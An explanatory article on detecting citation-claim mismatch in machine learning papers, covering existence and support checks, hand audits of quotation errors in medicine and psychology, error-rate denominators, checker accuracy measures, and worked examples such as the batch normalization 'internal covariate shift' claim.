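# Detecting citation-claim mismatch in machine learning papers

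## What it means for a citation to support a claim

A citation-claim mismatch, or miscitation, is a citation of a real work that does not support the claim it is attached to. Researchers cite earlier work to let readers check a statement without redoing the research behind it, and to credit the people who did that research. Both purposes rest largely on trust. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), which describes a citation-checking program of the same name, estimates that a careful reviewer reads end to end only a handful of the dozens of works a typical paper cites.

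Medical researchers have counted miscitations, which they call quotation errors, since the 1980s. A quotation error is major if the source contradicts or doesn't support the claim, and minor if the deviation is small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives an example of each from an early study. The major error is a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cites a source with no mention of the syndrome. The minor error is a reference to "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

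Language models that help write machine learning papers sometimes cite works that do not exist, a newer problem that is easier to count.

### Four outcomes for one citation

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Deleting repeated documents from the training data makes language models more accurate [7]." A reader who looks up reference 7 could find any of four things.

- The work does not exist. The title is plausible and the names may belong to real researchers, but nobody wrote the paper. This is a fabricated reference.
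- The work exists, and its subject is image compression. This is a miscitation.
- The work exists, and its authors did delete repeated documents, but they trained one small model and saw a gain on one English reading test. This is a miscitation too, though a milder one, since the claim is about language models in general.
- The work exists, and its authors found the gain in many models and on many tests. The citation supports the claim.

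The citing sentence is the one that carries the "[7]", and the evidence passage is the part of the cited work that should support it. An existence check tests whether the cited work exists and whether the citation gives its details correctly. The image-compression paper passes this check. A support check tests whether the cited work supports the citing sentence.

Most researchers divide the errors more finely. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four major errors: the source is on an unrelated topic, the source is on the right topic but doesn't address the claim, the claim misreports a value or interpretation, or the source reaches the opposite conclusion. A claim that has some basis in the source but goes beyond it is a minor error. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nine categories of error, and the checking system BibAgent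 uses five.

### A lookup and a judgement

Checking whether a cited work exists requires only a database. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a program that sends a reference to three public indexes of scholarly work (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and returns a result within seconds. Samsonau's program works similarly when an entry includes a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. Without one, it searches by title and first author's surname, scores up to ten candidates on title, authors, year and venue, and accepts the best one if its score is high enough.

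A missing database record does not prove that a reference is fabricated, because databases have gaps and reference lists have typos. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, found no title match in Semantic Scholar for 239 entries. The study then searched publishers' pages and the web by hand. It classified a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and the entry contained demonstrably false details. An entry that merely lacked an author or a venue did not count.

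*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) divides a support check into three steps: find the text in the citing paper that discusses the cited work, find the matching evidence in the cited work, and decide whether the two agree. Finding the evidence requires the full text, because an abstract gives the headline result and leaves out most of its conditions. When He and colleagues had experts mark the evidence in full papers by hand, the experts picked about seven sentences per claim. Full texts are not always available. For a typical paper with 50 references, Samsonau's program can download 30. The evidence may also be in a table or figure, which is common enough that Sarol and colleagues mention having to leave such cases out.

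The last step is a judgement about meaning. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposes a test for text written by language models that works just as well for papers. A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it after "According to this source" is added to the front. In one example, the sentence says that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth and the album's release date but not his age. The sentence passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates.

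Automatic checkers often use an entailment model for this step, which classifies one text as supporting, contradicting or neutral to another. If the evidence passage is about one small model and the citing sentence is about all language models, the correct label is "neutral".

The "according to" test does not assess whether a claim is true, so a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. *Citation / Claim Audit Kit*, which an AI agent wrote and Shiro Takagi edited, includes an example of a true claim with the wrong citation. The citing authors wrote that mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks, replace the ordinary feed-forward layers in modern language models. That is true of many current models, but the authors cited the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design on which those models build. That paper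 describes only the ordinary layers. In the agent's experiment, a language model rated 6 of 20 citations as less than fully supported. That share means little because the model worked from memory and read none of the sources, but anyone can check the Transformer example against the 2017 paper.

### What citations are for

The citing authors may have only wanted to credit the people who designed the Transformer and its feed-forward layers. If so, they cited the right paper in a misleading place.

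Citations serve several purposes besides supporting a finding. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens et al., 2016) sorts 1,969 citations from natural language processing papers into seven functions. Of the citations, 1,021 (52%) were for background, 365 for the use of someone's method or data, and 344 for comparison with other work. The rest gave a motivation, pointed to future work, or marked a continuation or extension of earlier work. The dataset oversamples the rarer functions, so the share of background citations is probably higher in ordinary papers.

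Anyone counting miscitations needs to consider what each citation is for, because the full support check fits citations that serve as evidence. A sentence such as "language models have attracted wide interest [3–9]" contains no finding to verify, so the question is whether the cited works are about language models. If authors write that they extracted features "in the manner of" an earlier paper, the question is whether that paper describes the method.

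Samsonau uses the distinction to score whole papers. A citation that serves as evidence has a weight of 1.0, one that credits a method 0.8, and one that only gives context 0.2, so a failed support check on a context citation hardly affects the score. Samsonau chose these weights as starting values and did not derive them from data. Some such adjustment still seems necessary. Requiring an evidence passage for every background citation will produce many error reports that no reader would care about, but if a checker skips all of these citations, it will miss authors who pad their reference lists with irrelevant work.

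### What to count

Even for citations that plainly serve as evidence, researchers have to decide what one citation is.

Authors often cite several works at a single point, as in "[2–5]". *CiteME* (2024), a test of whether language models can name the paper behind a passage, reports that at least 55% of the excerpts in an older dataset of arXiv preprints cited several papers together, as did at least 27% in an older dataset of computational linguistics papers. A rater can judge the group as a whole or each work in it, and the annotators for *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical text with citations, did both. The two judgments can differ. For example, if one paper shows a gain for English and another shows it for Chinese, the pair fully supports a sentence about both languages, but each paper alone supports it only partially.

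Sarol and colleagues gave a separate label to citations where the annotators could not tell what the citing author had taken from the source, which often happened when several sources were cited together. This was their largest error category, with 417 of 3,063 citations. The share of citations containing an error is 39.2% with this category included and 25.6% without it.

Claims can also extend beyond the citing sentence. Sarol's annotators marked an average of 1.12 sentences per citation, while Jurgens and colleagues report 1.6 for computational linguistics. In *MultiCite*, Lauscher, Ko and colleagues (2021) found passages of up to 14 sentences, though they had picked papers that discuss one source at length. In one of their examples, researchers mention the published results of BERT, an early language model, and then report that their own reimplementation performs about as well. The second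 statement is the citing authors' own finding, so the BERT paper shouldn't be expected to contain it. A checker misses part of the claim if it reads too little text, and if it reads too much, it looks in the source for support for statements the citing authors added. To address this, He and colleagues have a language model rewrite each claim before the check, keeping only the part the source ought to support.

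Partial support is harder to settle. Suppose the invented sentence about repeated documents ended "more accurate and cheaper to train [7]", and the cited paper had measured only accuracy. *CLATTER* (2025) would reject the claim, because its method splits a claim into its smallest statements and requires the source to entail all of them. He et al. would record a minor error. *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system that writes literature surveys, would count the citation as supported, because its reported rate combines partial and full support.

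The error rate also depends on whether errors are divided by the number of references or the number of quotations. Authors may cite the same reference in several places, and many medical studies divided the errors in all those places by the number of references. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, found 1.66 quotations per reference in the four studies that reported both numbers. At that ratio, 20 errors among 100 references give a rate of 20% per reference but 12% per quotation. Baethge and Jergas put the error rate in medicine at 25.4% in a 2015 review, but got 17.0% when they recalculated the same 28 studies with an estimated number of quotations.

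### Scoring checkers and raters

Badalova and Mayr (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026) tested five existence checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Their counts for one tool, RefChecker, illustrate the usual measures, which also apply to support checks if miscitations are counted instead of faulty references.

| | Faulty references | Valid references |
|---|---|---|
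| Flagged by the tool | 32 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 35 |

- **Prevalence** is the true share of faulty items: 33 of 104, or 32%.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty items that the checker flags: 32 of 33, or 97%.
- **Specificity** is the share of valid items that it leaves unflagged: 35 of 71, or 49%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are faulty: 32 of 68, or 47%.
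- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a single number from 0 to 1 that stays low if either of them is low: here 0.63.

RefChecker missed almost none of the faulty references but flagged half of the valid ones. HalluCiteChecker, another of the tools, flagged only 20 valid references but missed 15 of the 33 faulty ones. Both tools had a precision of 47%. Precision also depends on the share of references that are faulty, so it would be lower for both tools on an ordinary reference list with few faulty entries.

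When a checker chooses among more than two labels, researchers often compute macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. In He and colleagues' experiments, nine fine-tuned classifiers averaged a macro-F1 of 0.44 when given only the cited paper's abstract and 0.55 when given the sentences that experts had picked from the full text.

All these measures assume that somebody knows the right answers. For support checks, human raters supply them, and researchers report the raters' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 citations correct and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so they achieved 8 of the 18 further agreements possible, and kappa is 0.44.

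Reported agreement between raters varies widely. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 0.73, which they considered good, but only seven of their 46 medical studies reported a figure. The three experts in the study by He and colleagues reached 0.75 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Sarol and colleagues' life sciences students agreed almost perfectly on which sentences discussed the cited work (0.96). Their agreement on whether the citation was accurate, and if not, what was wrong with it, started at 0.18 and rose to 0.31 after further training. Sarol and colleagues think specialists in each paper's topic might have agreed more often, but could not hire them.

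## Hand checks of citations in medicine and psychology

In 1985, De Lacey and two colleagues compared 300 references in medical journals with their sources and found quotation errors in 15% of them. Other medical researchers have since repeated this check dozens of times, usually in the journals of their own specialty. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 of these studies. Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas added 18 more, for a total of 46 studies and 32,074 quotations.

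### How a hand audit works

Most auditors pick a few journals and check a few hundred references selected from them at random; the median in the 2025 review is 235 references per study. They rarely choose the journals at random. Of the 15 studies that Mogull reanalysed in 2017, only one did so. In the others, the researchers chose journals they thought would represent the field.

Some researchers instead take one article and check the papers that cite it. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* grades 50 texts that cite the same 2020 paper. Baethge and Jergas exclude such audits, since researchers may pick an article because they have noticed people misquoting it. In one such audit, 53 of 150 citations of a hand surgery paper contained a major error. Sarol and colleagues also started from cited articles, using 100 highly cited ones.

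The auditors then try to obtain the full text of each source. In an audit of journals on burns, they could not find 4 of 117 sources. Jergas and Baethge removed untraceable references from the total, so a fabricated reference would not count as a quotation error in their figures.

Next, raters, ideally two working independently, compare each citing sentence with its source. At least two raters did so in 15 of the 28 studies in the 2015 review. Raters are usually specialists, so most audits cover a single specialty.

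Mogull collected examples of how raters distinguish major errors from minor ones. One paper stated that its human subjects had blood lead levels below those usually associated with kidney failure. It cited a study of rats that were poisoned with lead when young and still had kidney problems after their blood lead returned to normal. This is a major error because the source contradicts the claim. Another paper stated that earlier researchers had found no association between vitamin A in the blood and cancer. The source covered only breast cancer, and the raters called the error minor.

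Raters also need a rule for loosely worded claims. In their own audit, Mertens and Baethge considered sentences of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated about" some topic. Strictly, the cited source should say that psychiatrists have long debated the topic, but Mertens and Baethge also accepted a source that was itself an example of the debate. Jergas and Baethge believe most auditors were similarly lenient.

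Many auditors have a third category, the secondary quotation, in which a paper cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. The finding may be reported correctly, but readers have to follow another reference to reach the evidence, and the wrong people get the credit.

When two raters disagree, they usually discuss the case until they agree. Three of the studies in Mogull's review reported how often the raters had agreed, and the rates ranged from 83% to 90%. In the 2025 review, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across studies, with a mean of 0.73. Only one study in the 2015 review gave separate figures for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26. The counts of major errors are therefore probably more trustworthy than those of minor errors.

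None of these reviews reports the time or cost of checking a citation by hand. For comparison, He and colleagues estimate that their automatic check costs about 1.1 cents per citation, nearly all of it for finding the evidence in the full text.

### One quotation in six

Baethge and Jergas combined the studies in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that accounts for each study's size and the differences between studies.

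| Type of error | Studies | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The rates for the separate types do not add up to the total, because not every study reported every type.

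The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average. The prediction interval shows where the result of one new study would probably fall, and it is much wider because results vary so much between studies. I², a standard measure of this variation, is 98% for all errors, so almost none of the variation is due to sampling chance. The average is a rough indication that miscitations are common, but it doesn't reliably predict the rate in any particular journal.

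The error rate has not measurably improved since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas fitted a line to the studies' error rates by year of quotation and found a slope close to zero (−0.002 per year in log-odds, confidence interval −0.03 to 0.02). Over ten years, that interval would allow a rate of 17% to fall to about 13% or rise to about 20%, so the data rule out a large change but not a modest one.

Publication bias could distort the average if researchers publish an audit only when they find many errors. A common sign of this bias is that small studies report higher rates than large ones. Baethge and Jergas found no clear evidence of this pattern using Egger's test. They also used trim-and-fill, which estimates the results of missing studies from gaps in the published ones. This added four hypothetical studies with higher error rates and raised the total error rate to 18.7%. Neither method can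 show whether researchers tend to audit journals they suspect of carelessness.

Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Baethge and Jergas also mention an earlier audit by Baethge in which only 5% of the wrong quotations were of negligible importance to the citing paper's message, 74% were of intermediate importance and 21% were highly important.

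### References or quotations

The three reviews of medical journals report quite different total error rates: 25.4% in 2015, 14.5% in 2017 and 16.9% in 2025. The 2015 review, by Jergas and Baethge, put major errors at 11.9% and minor errors at 11.5%, both well above the corresponding later figures. Most of the difference arises because the reviewers used different denominators.

Suppose a paper has 10 references and cites four of them once and six of them twice, for a total of 16 quotations. An auditor checks all 16 and finds four errors, two in the quotations of one reference and one each in the quotations of two others. The auditor could report any of the first three rates below, and a later reviewer could arrive at the fourth.

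| What is divided | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by quotations | 4 / 16 | 25% |
| Errors by references | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| References with an error by all references | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| References with an error by estimated quotations | 3 / 16 | 19% |

Only the first figure is the share of quotations that are wrong. The second is too high because the auditor had 16 chances to find an error but divided the number of errors by 10. It could exceed 100% for a paper with many errors, so it isn't a true percentage.

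The 15 studies in Mogull's data contained 804 errors. Dividing by their 3,337 references gives an error rate of 24.1%, close to the 2015 figure, while dividing by an estimated 5,535 quotations gives 14.5%. Mogull also left out secondary quotations where the data allowed it. Jergas and Baethge had counted these as minor errors, and their total error rate would have been 21.5% without them.

Mogull's correction may be too large, however. Ten of the 15 studies didn't report the number of quotations, so he estimated it by multiplying their number of references by 1.66. That works if the auditors checked every quotation of each reference and counted every error, but four of the ten studies recorded only the worst error for each reference, one recorded the least serious, one looked at the first quotation, and four did not explain their choice. Mogull thinks that recording the worst error makes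 his rate slightly too high. But dividing by all the estimated quotations tends to make it too low, as in the last row of the table, because the auditors never counted a second error in the same reference.

The five studies in Mogull's table with a known number of quotations contain 367 errors in 1,720 quotations (21.3%). The ten with an estimated number have an error rate of 11.5%. One study of children's orthopaedics, with a rate of 34.2%, accounts for part of the gap, but the other four still average 17.5%. Baethge and Jergas found the same pattern in their larger collection, with rates of 21.5% in the 24 studies that needed no estimate and 12.7% in the 22 that did. They therefore consider their overall figure conservative. The auditors who counted quotations may also have been stricter or more thorough, but the true rate in medicine could well be closer to one in five than one in six.

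The choice of journals matters too. In Mogull's recalculation, two audits of orthopaedic journals, with samples from 2007–8 and 2009, had rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Both audits included the American and British editions of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where their rates were close: 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British. The difference in the overall rates may therefore come from the other journals in each sample.

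### Psychology

*The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) avoided the denominator problem by counting claims. It compared 3,347 citing claims from 89 articles in eight leading psychology journals with the original findings. Of these claims, 81.2% were accurate, 9.3% left out important nuances and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the source. The number of authors and the seniority of the first author made no difference to accuracy.

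The last figure is close to the 8.0% for major errors in medicine, although the two fields use slightly different thresholds. A supplement to the psychology study, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, explains how the raters coded claims. They gave a middle score to a claim about support for other people in general, because the source covered only sacrifices between romantic partners, but they gave the worst score to a claim about offline bullying, because the source measured only cyberbullying. Both claims apply a finding to a situation that the researchers had not studied, so another rater could reasonably have given them the same score.

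The raters' judgment is more doubtful in another example. The citing authors wrote that feeling connected to one's community "is related to" less depression and anxiety. In the source, community connectedness did not predict either condition once the researchers accounted for support from family and friends. The raters called this a direct contradiction, but the source does not necessarily contradict the claim, because connectedness could be related to both conditions even if it adds nothing to a prediction that already includes support from family and friends.

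Some miscitations spread because authors copy them from each other. *Telephone Games* traces how psychologists came to use the inverse efficiency score, which combines speed and accuracy into one number. Most relied on what earlier researchers had said about the score without checking the primary sources. Some attributed it to the wrong authors, and others cited articles in its favour that did not support its use. Jergas and Baethge mention an estimate from physics that authors copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the originals. The estimate is based on how misprints spread between lists, but an author who copies a misprint may still have read the paper.

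### Would machine learning be similar?

Similar error rates in other fields are a reason to expect miscitations in machine learning too. Jergas and Baethge cite an ecology study of 306 references in which 7.2% did not support the statement, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary. They report comparable findings from marine biology, geography and veterinary medicine. These studies don't give a rate for machine learning, and even another audit in medicine could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

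Cited sources are easier to access in machine learning than in biomedicine. The program described in *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) found free full texts for 86% of 275 references in computer science and machine learning papers, but for only 35% of 458 in biomedicine. Auditors in machine learning would therefore have fewer sources to leave out. Authors in the field also have less excuse for citing a paper after reading only the abstract, though they may not actually read more of it.

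Many of these free texts are preprints, which researchers post online before peer review and can later revise. A claim may match the first version of a preprint but not the last, so an auditor needs to know which version the citing authors read. The lack of peer review may matter less, because most of the medical audits covered peer-reviewed articles, whose reviewers had already had a chance to catch the errors.

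Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, found that the 2026 reviewer guidelines of four large AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) don't specify how to assess whether a citation supports its claim. ICLR encourages reviewers to look up related work and citations, but doesn't say how many. Fang and colleagues also interviewed 12 reviewers, half of them from AI. The reviewers said they checked citations selectively and gave them a lower priority than other parts of the review.

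Conference deadlines could make citation errors more common. Baethge and Jergas think, from their experience as authors and editors, that errors happen more easily under time pressure, but they have no data on this.

In medicine, 14 studies found no association between the number of references and the error rate, while two found an association. If the rate stays the same, longer lists still mean more errors per paper. The papers that Mocan and colleagues ran through their program had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims with citations. At the medical rates, about ten of those 60 claims would contain an error, and five of the errors would be major.

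The medical figures also largely predate the use of language models in writing papers. The most recent quotations in the 2025 review are from 2022, and Baethge and Jergas suggest their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected. They expect that AI could increase quotation errors among authors who rely on it uncritically and reduce them among authors who use it to check their references.

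## Claims in machine learning and AI safety papers traced to their sources

No published audit appears to give a miscitation rate for papers on machine learning, natural language processing or AI safety. Several studies come close, but they either check something other than whether the cited source supports the claim, or check very few citations.

### Why there is no rate yet

The largest counts in the field are of references, not claims. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of ways to test AI systems that do research, lists two of them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) screened 741,656 references in computational linguistics papers, and *GhostCite* (2026) screened about 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers. Both checked whether the references existed. For *GhostCite*, reviewers looked up 2,530 suspicious references in databases such as Google Scholar and compared the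 details of any work they found with the reference. The procedure did not require them to read the citing sentence.

That lookup took about a month, and a support check of the same references would take longer.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker to search 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three machine learning venues for objective mistakes. The checker reported an average of 4.7 per paper, and human experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 reported mistakes they examined. Mathematical mistakes were the most common kind, so the average is weak evidence about citation errors.

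Researchers who compare claims with sources usually do so to test a checker, and a good test set needs many errors. According to the survey, all 6,350 entries in BibAgent's main set are errors. Liu and colleagues distorted correct citations because real errors take a long time to collect. Neither set can be used to estimate how common miscitations are.

Mocan and colleagues tested a program on 145 real citations from eight manuscripts. A human annotator judged each citation without seeing the program's label, although the program had proposed the citing sentences and evidence passages. The program's label matched the annotator's for 71% of the citations. Most of the disagreements were citations that the program labeled partially supported and the annotator labeled supported. Counting the program's warnings across thousands of papers would therefore probably overestimate the rate of citation-claim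 mismatch.

The nearest field with a proper hand count is information and library science, where He and colleagues had three experts label 1,444 citations. The miscitation rate was within the range found by earlier audits in other fields. However, the sample favours highly cited sources, because they ranked pairs of papers by the source's citation count and worked from the top 2,000.

The only figure for machine learning itself comes from the spot check in *Citation / Claim Audit Kit*, where a language model working from memory found fault with 6 of 20 citations. Even if all 20 verdicts were right and the citations were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 52%. The post suggests running the check on a large set of recent preprints to find the base rate.

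An audit of only about 220 randomly chosen citations would be enough to estimate the mismatch rate to within five percentage points, if the true rate is near the 17% found in medicine. The typical medical audit is about that size.

AI safety papers would be harder to audit than most because many of their sources are company reports, blog posts and forum discussions, which scholarly databases often don't index. *GhostCite* puts references to websites, blogs and code repositories in a separate category. Web pages can also change after they are cited, so an auditor may not find the text that the citing authors read.

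Without an audit, readers can only trace individual claims by hand. This can show how a citing sentence departs from its source, but not how often such mismatches occur, because people trace the claims that already look suspicious.

### A misconduct study cited for citation practices

Liu and colleagues' paper on incorrect citations appears to contain an incorrect citation. They begin their summary of earlier research with people who checked citations manually, and they state that Fanelli "conducted a cross-disciplinary statistical survey of citation practices".

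The reference is to Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), a review of surveys that asked scientists whether they, or colleagues they knew of, had ever fabricated or falsified data. Fanelli found 21 surveys and pooled the results of 18. About 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once, and about 14% knew of a colleague who had.

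Fanelli's article doesn't discuss how scientists cite each other's work. He even left out plagiarism, the form of misconduct most closely connected with citation, because he held that it does not distort scientific knowledge. He also excluded surveys that asked about plagiarism and fabrication in the same question.

The description is partly fair, since Fanelli's article is statistical and covers several disciplines, though most of the surveys were of medical or biomedical researchers. He also collected answers about a loose group of "questionable research practices", and one of the many survey questions could conceivably have touched on citation, but that wouldn't make the article a survey of citation practices.

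This is a major error by the medical standard, because the source doesn't support the claim. In Liu and colleagues' own scheme, it would probably be "No Evidence", the category that language models recognised most easily in their tests. An existence check would not catch it, because the author, year, title and journal are all correct.

The error matters little because it is in a background sentence, and nothing in Liu and colleagues' dataset or experiments depends on it. The same paragraph correctly reports the three error rates from Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review. The error is most likely to mislead a reader who looks up Fanelli's article to learn about citations.

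### One in four, or one in seventeen

In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) measured how closely citing sentences match their sources. They write that earlier studies found that "between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 citations" supported claims that did not match the cited paper's results.

They credit this range to Todd, Guest and colleagues (2010), but that paper's title, *One in four citations in marine biology papers is inappropriate*, gives a different number. Todd and colleagues checked one citation from each of 198 papers in 33 marine biology journals against its source. The source clearly supported the claim in 75.8% of cases. Support was ambiguous in 10.6% and absent in 6.0%, and the remaining 7.6% cited a secondary source instead of the original.

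The error rate depends on which of these groups count as errors.

| Citations counted as errors | Share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 6.0% | 1 in 17 |
| No support, or a secondary source | 13.6% | 1 in 7 |
| No support, or ambiguous support | 16.6% | 1 in 6 |
| All of the above | 24.2% | 1 in 4 |

The phrase "incongruous with the results" best describes the first row, but that row's figure of 1 in 17 is well below Chen and colleagues' range of 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. The figure in the title is above the range. The two middle rows are within it, but neither explains why the range has those limits.

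Chen and colleagues may not have meant the range as Todd's own result. Their sentence is about "studies" in the plural, and they may have cited Todd and colleagues to represent a group of them. The range is a reasonable summary of the wider literature. In medicine, the pooled rates are 8.0% for major errors and 16.9% for all errors. The closest match is the psychology study by Cobb and colleagues, in which 9.5% of claims mischaracterised the source and 18.8% had some kind of error. Chen and colleagues describe that study accurately in their next sentence, and they may have taken the numbers from it and misplaced the citation. They could also have taken the numbers from a passage in which Todd and colleagues discuss other people's audits, which would make this a secondary quotation.

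Either way, the claim is roughly right, but the cited paper is a poor source for it. The citation would badly mislead readers about what Todd and colleagues found, though not about how common miscitations are.

NeuroDojo's *Paper trail, or* (2010), a blog post published soon after the study, objects that the word "inappropriate" in Todd and colleagues' title lumps together problems of very different severity. It argues that only the 6% with no support are plainly wrong. Ambiguous citations are annoying but may do no harm, and citing a review article can be sensible because it saves space and may be easier to follow than a long list of original studies. The post also points out that the sample was not fully random, because Todd and colleagues considered only claims with a single reference.

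The objection about severity is a good one and applies to any audit that reports one total. Someone who repeats "one in four" without the categories quotes the title correctly but will still mislead most listeners. Even the 6% is uncertain, because it comes from 12 of 198 citations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10%.

An auditor who checks the wrong version of a source might record an error that doesn't exist. For example, Chen and colleagues write that Jurgens et al. sorted citations into six functions, whereas the 2016 preprint has seven. But Chen and colleagues cite the later version, a 2018 article, and Jurgens is one of the 2025 paper's three authors, so six is probably correct.

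### Internal covariate shift

The best-known example in machine learning is about why a popular method works. Batch normalization makes neural networks easier to train. A network learns from small batches of examples, and the method rescales the values that reach each neuron so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within the batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x in the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which scale and shift the result.

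Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. As a network learns, each layer changes, so the distribution of the next layer's inputs keeps changing too. They called this internal covariate shift and proposed that batch normalization helps by reducing it.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation. They added random noise after the batch normalization layers, changing its mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network with no batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and better than one without it. According to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), they concluded that the method doesn't help with covariate shift but does smooth the loss landscape, meaning that the network's error changes less abruptly as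 its parameters change.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt used the same example that year in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, an essay on bad habits in the field, including presenting speculation as explanation. They complained that Ioffe and Szegedy had never specified how to measure the change in distribution, and that later authors had still repeated the idea as fact.

Recent papers still say that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift. *SMFD-UNet* (2026), a paper on sharpening blurred photographs of faces, states that batch normalization "solves internal covariate shift in neural networks". *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial, describes internal covariate shift as a problem that slows training, and batch normalization as a way to reduce it. Neither passage mentions that anyone has disputed the claim.

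These sentences are out of date, but they are not clearly miscitations. Ioffe and Szegedy did propose that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift, so their paper supports that claim. "Solves" is too strong, and a strict rater might record a minor error. A checker that reads only the citing sentence and the 2015 paper cannot discover that later researchers tested the idea and rejected it. The citing authors also have a reasonable excuse, because they use batch normalization as a standard component and their results don't depend on why it works.

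A paper can easily describe the idea that BatchNorm works by reducing internal covariate shift without endorsing it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023), for example, says that some published papers "argue" this.

*Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) is closer to a real miscitation because it cites the critics. It describes batch normalization as a remedy for internal covariate shift, then says later work established "additional benefits beyond distributional stability", citing Santurkar and colleagues. They did identify another benefit, a smoother loss landscape. But "additional" implies that they accepted the original benefit, when their main finding was that stability does not explain the method's success.

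A lenient rater could pass this sentence by reading "additional" as "other than the one first proposed", while a stricter rater would say that it presents a rebuttal as a supplement. Rating it a minor error seems fairest, because the paper is mainly about a different effect, the tendency of some networks' weights to drift towards negative values, and its experiments don't depend on how the dispute is settled.

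The dispute may not be entirely settled. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* points out that the mathematical analysis by Santurkar and colleagues covers only adding a single batch normalization layer to an ordinary network at one moment in training. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) mentions a later study's argument that internal covariate shift is crucial to understanding the method after all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation does not seem valid.

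*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) handles the disagreement well. It reports that the 2018 work favours smoothing over the original explanation, and adds that the two views are complementary and that smoothing is easier to test. The addition is the citing author's own opinion, so an auditor shouldn't expect to find it in the source.

Researchers in other fields have counted how often authors cite a critique and repeat the criticised idea anyway. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications debunking a scientific myth. Of these, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 (7%) were critical. Letrud and Hernes suggest that criticising a widespread myth may help to spread it. Nobody appears to have made the same count for papers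 that cite Santurkar and colleagues.

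## A measure of fidelity across 13 million citations

Experts can check a few hundred citations by hand, which is too few to compare many fields or find which authors cite most carefully. Chen and colleagues instead used three small language models to score about 13 million citations for fidelity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fidelity is how closely a citing sentence matches the most similar finding in the cited paper. Researchers can use the scores to compare groups of citations, but not to tell how many citations are wrong.

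### Choosing the citations

Chen and colleagues took their papers from S2ORC, a collection of machine-readable research papers. They started with records of 136 million papers and report that about 42 million were left after they removed those that were not in English or had no full text. That number is hard to reconcile with the count from the Allen Institute for AI, which built the collection and lists about 12 million full texts in the release with 136 million records. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) gives counts by field for a later version that add up to about 11 million. Chen and colleagues may have used a newer and larger release.

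They then looked for sentences that report a finding from a single source. A sentence qualified if it cited one paper, in brackets, at its end, and passed a classifier that recognises background citations. They trained this classifier on 27,052 labelled examples, and it reached an F1 of 0.81.

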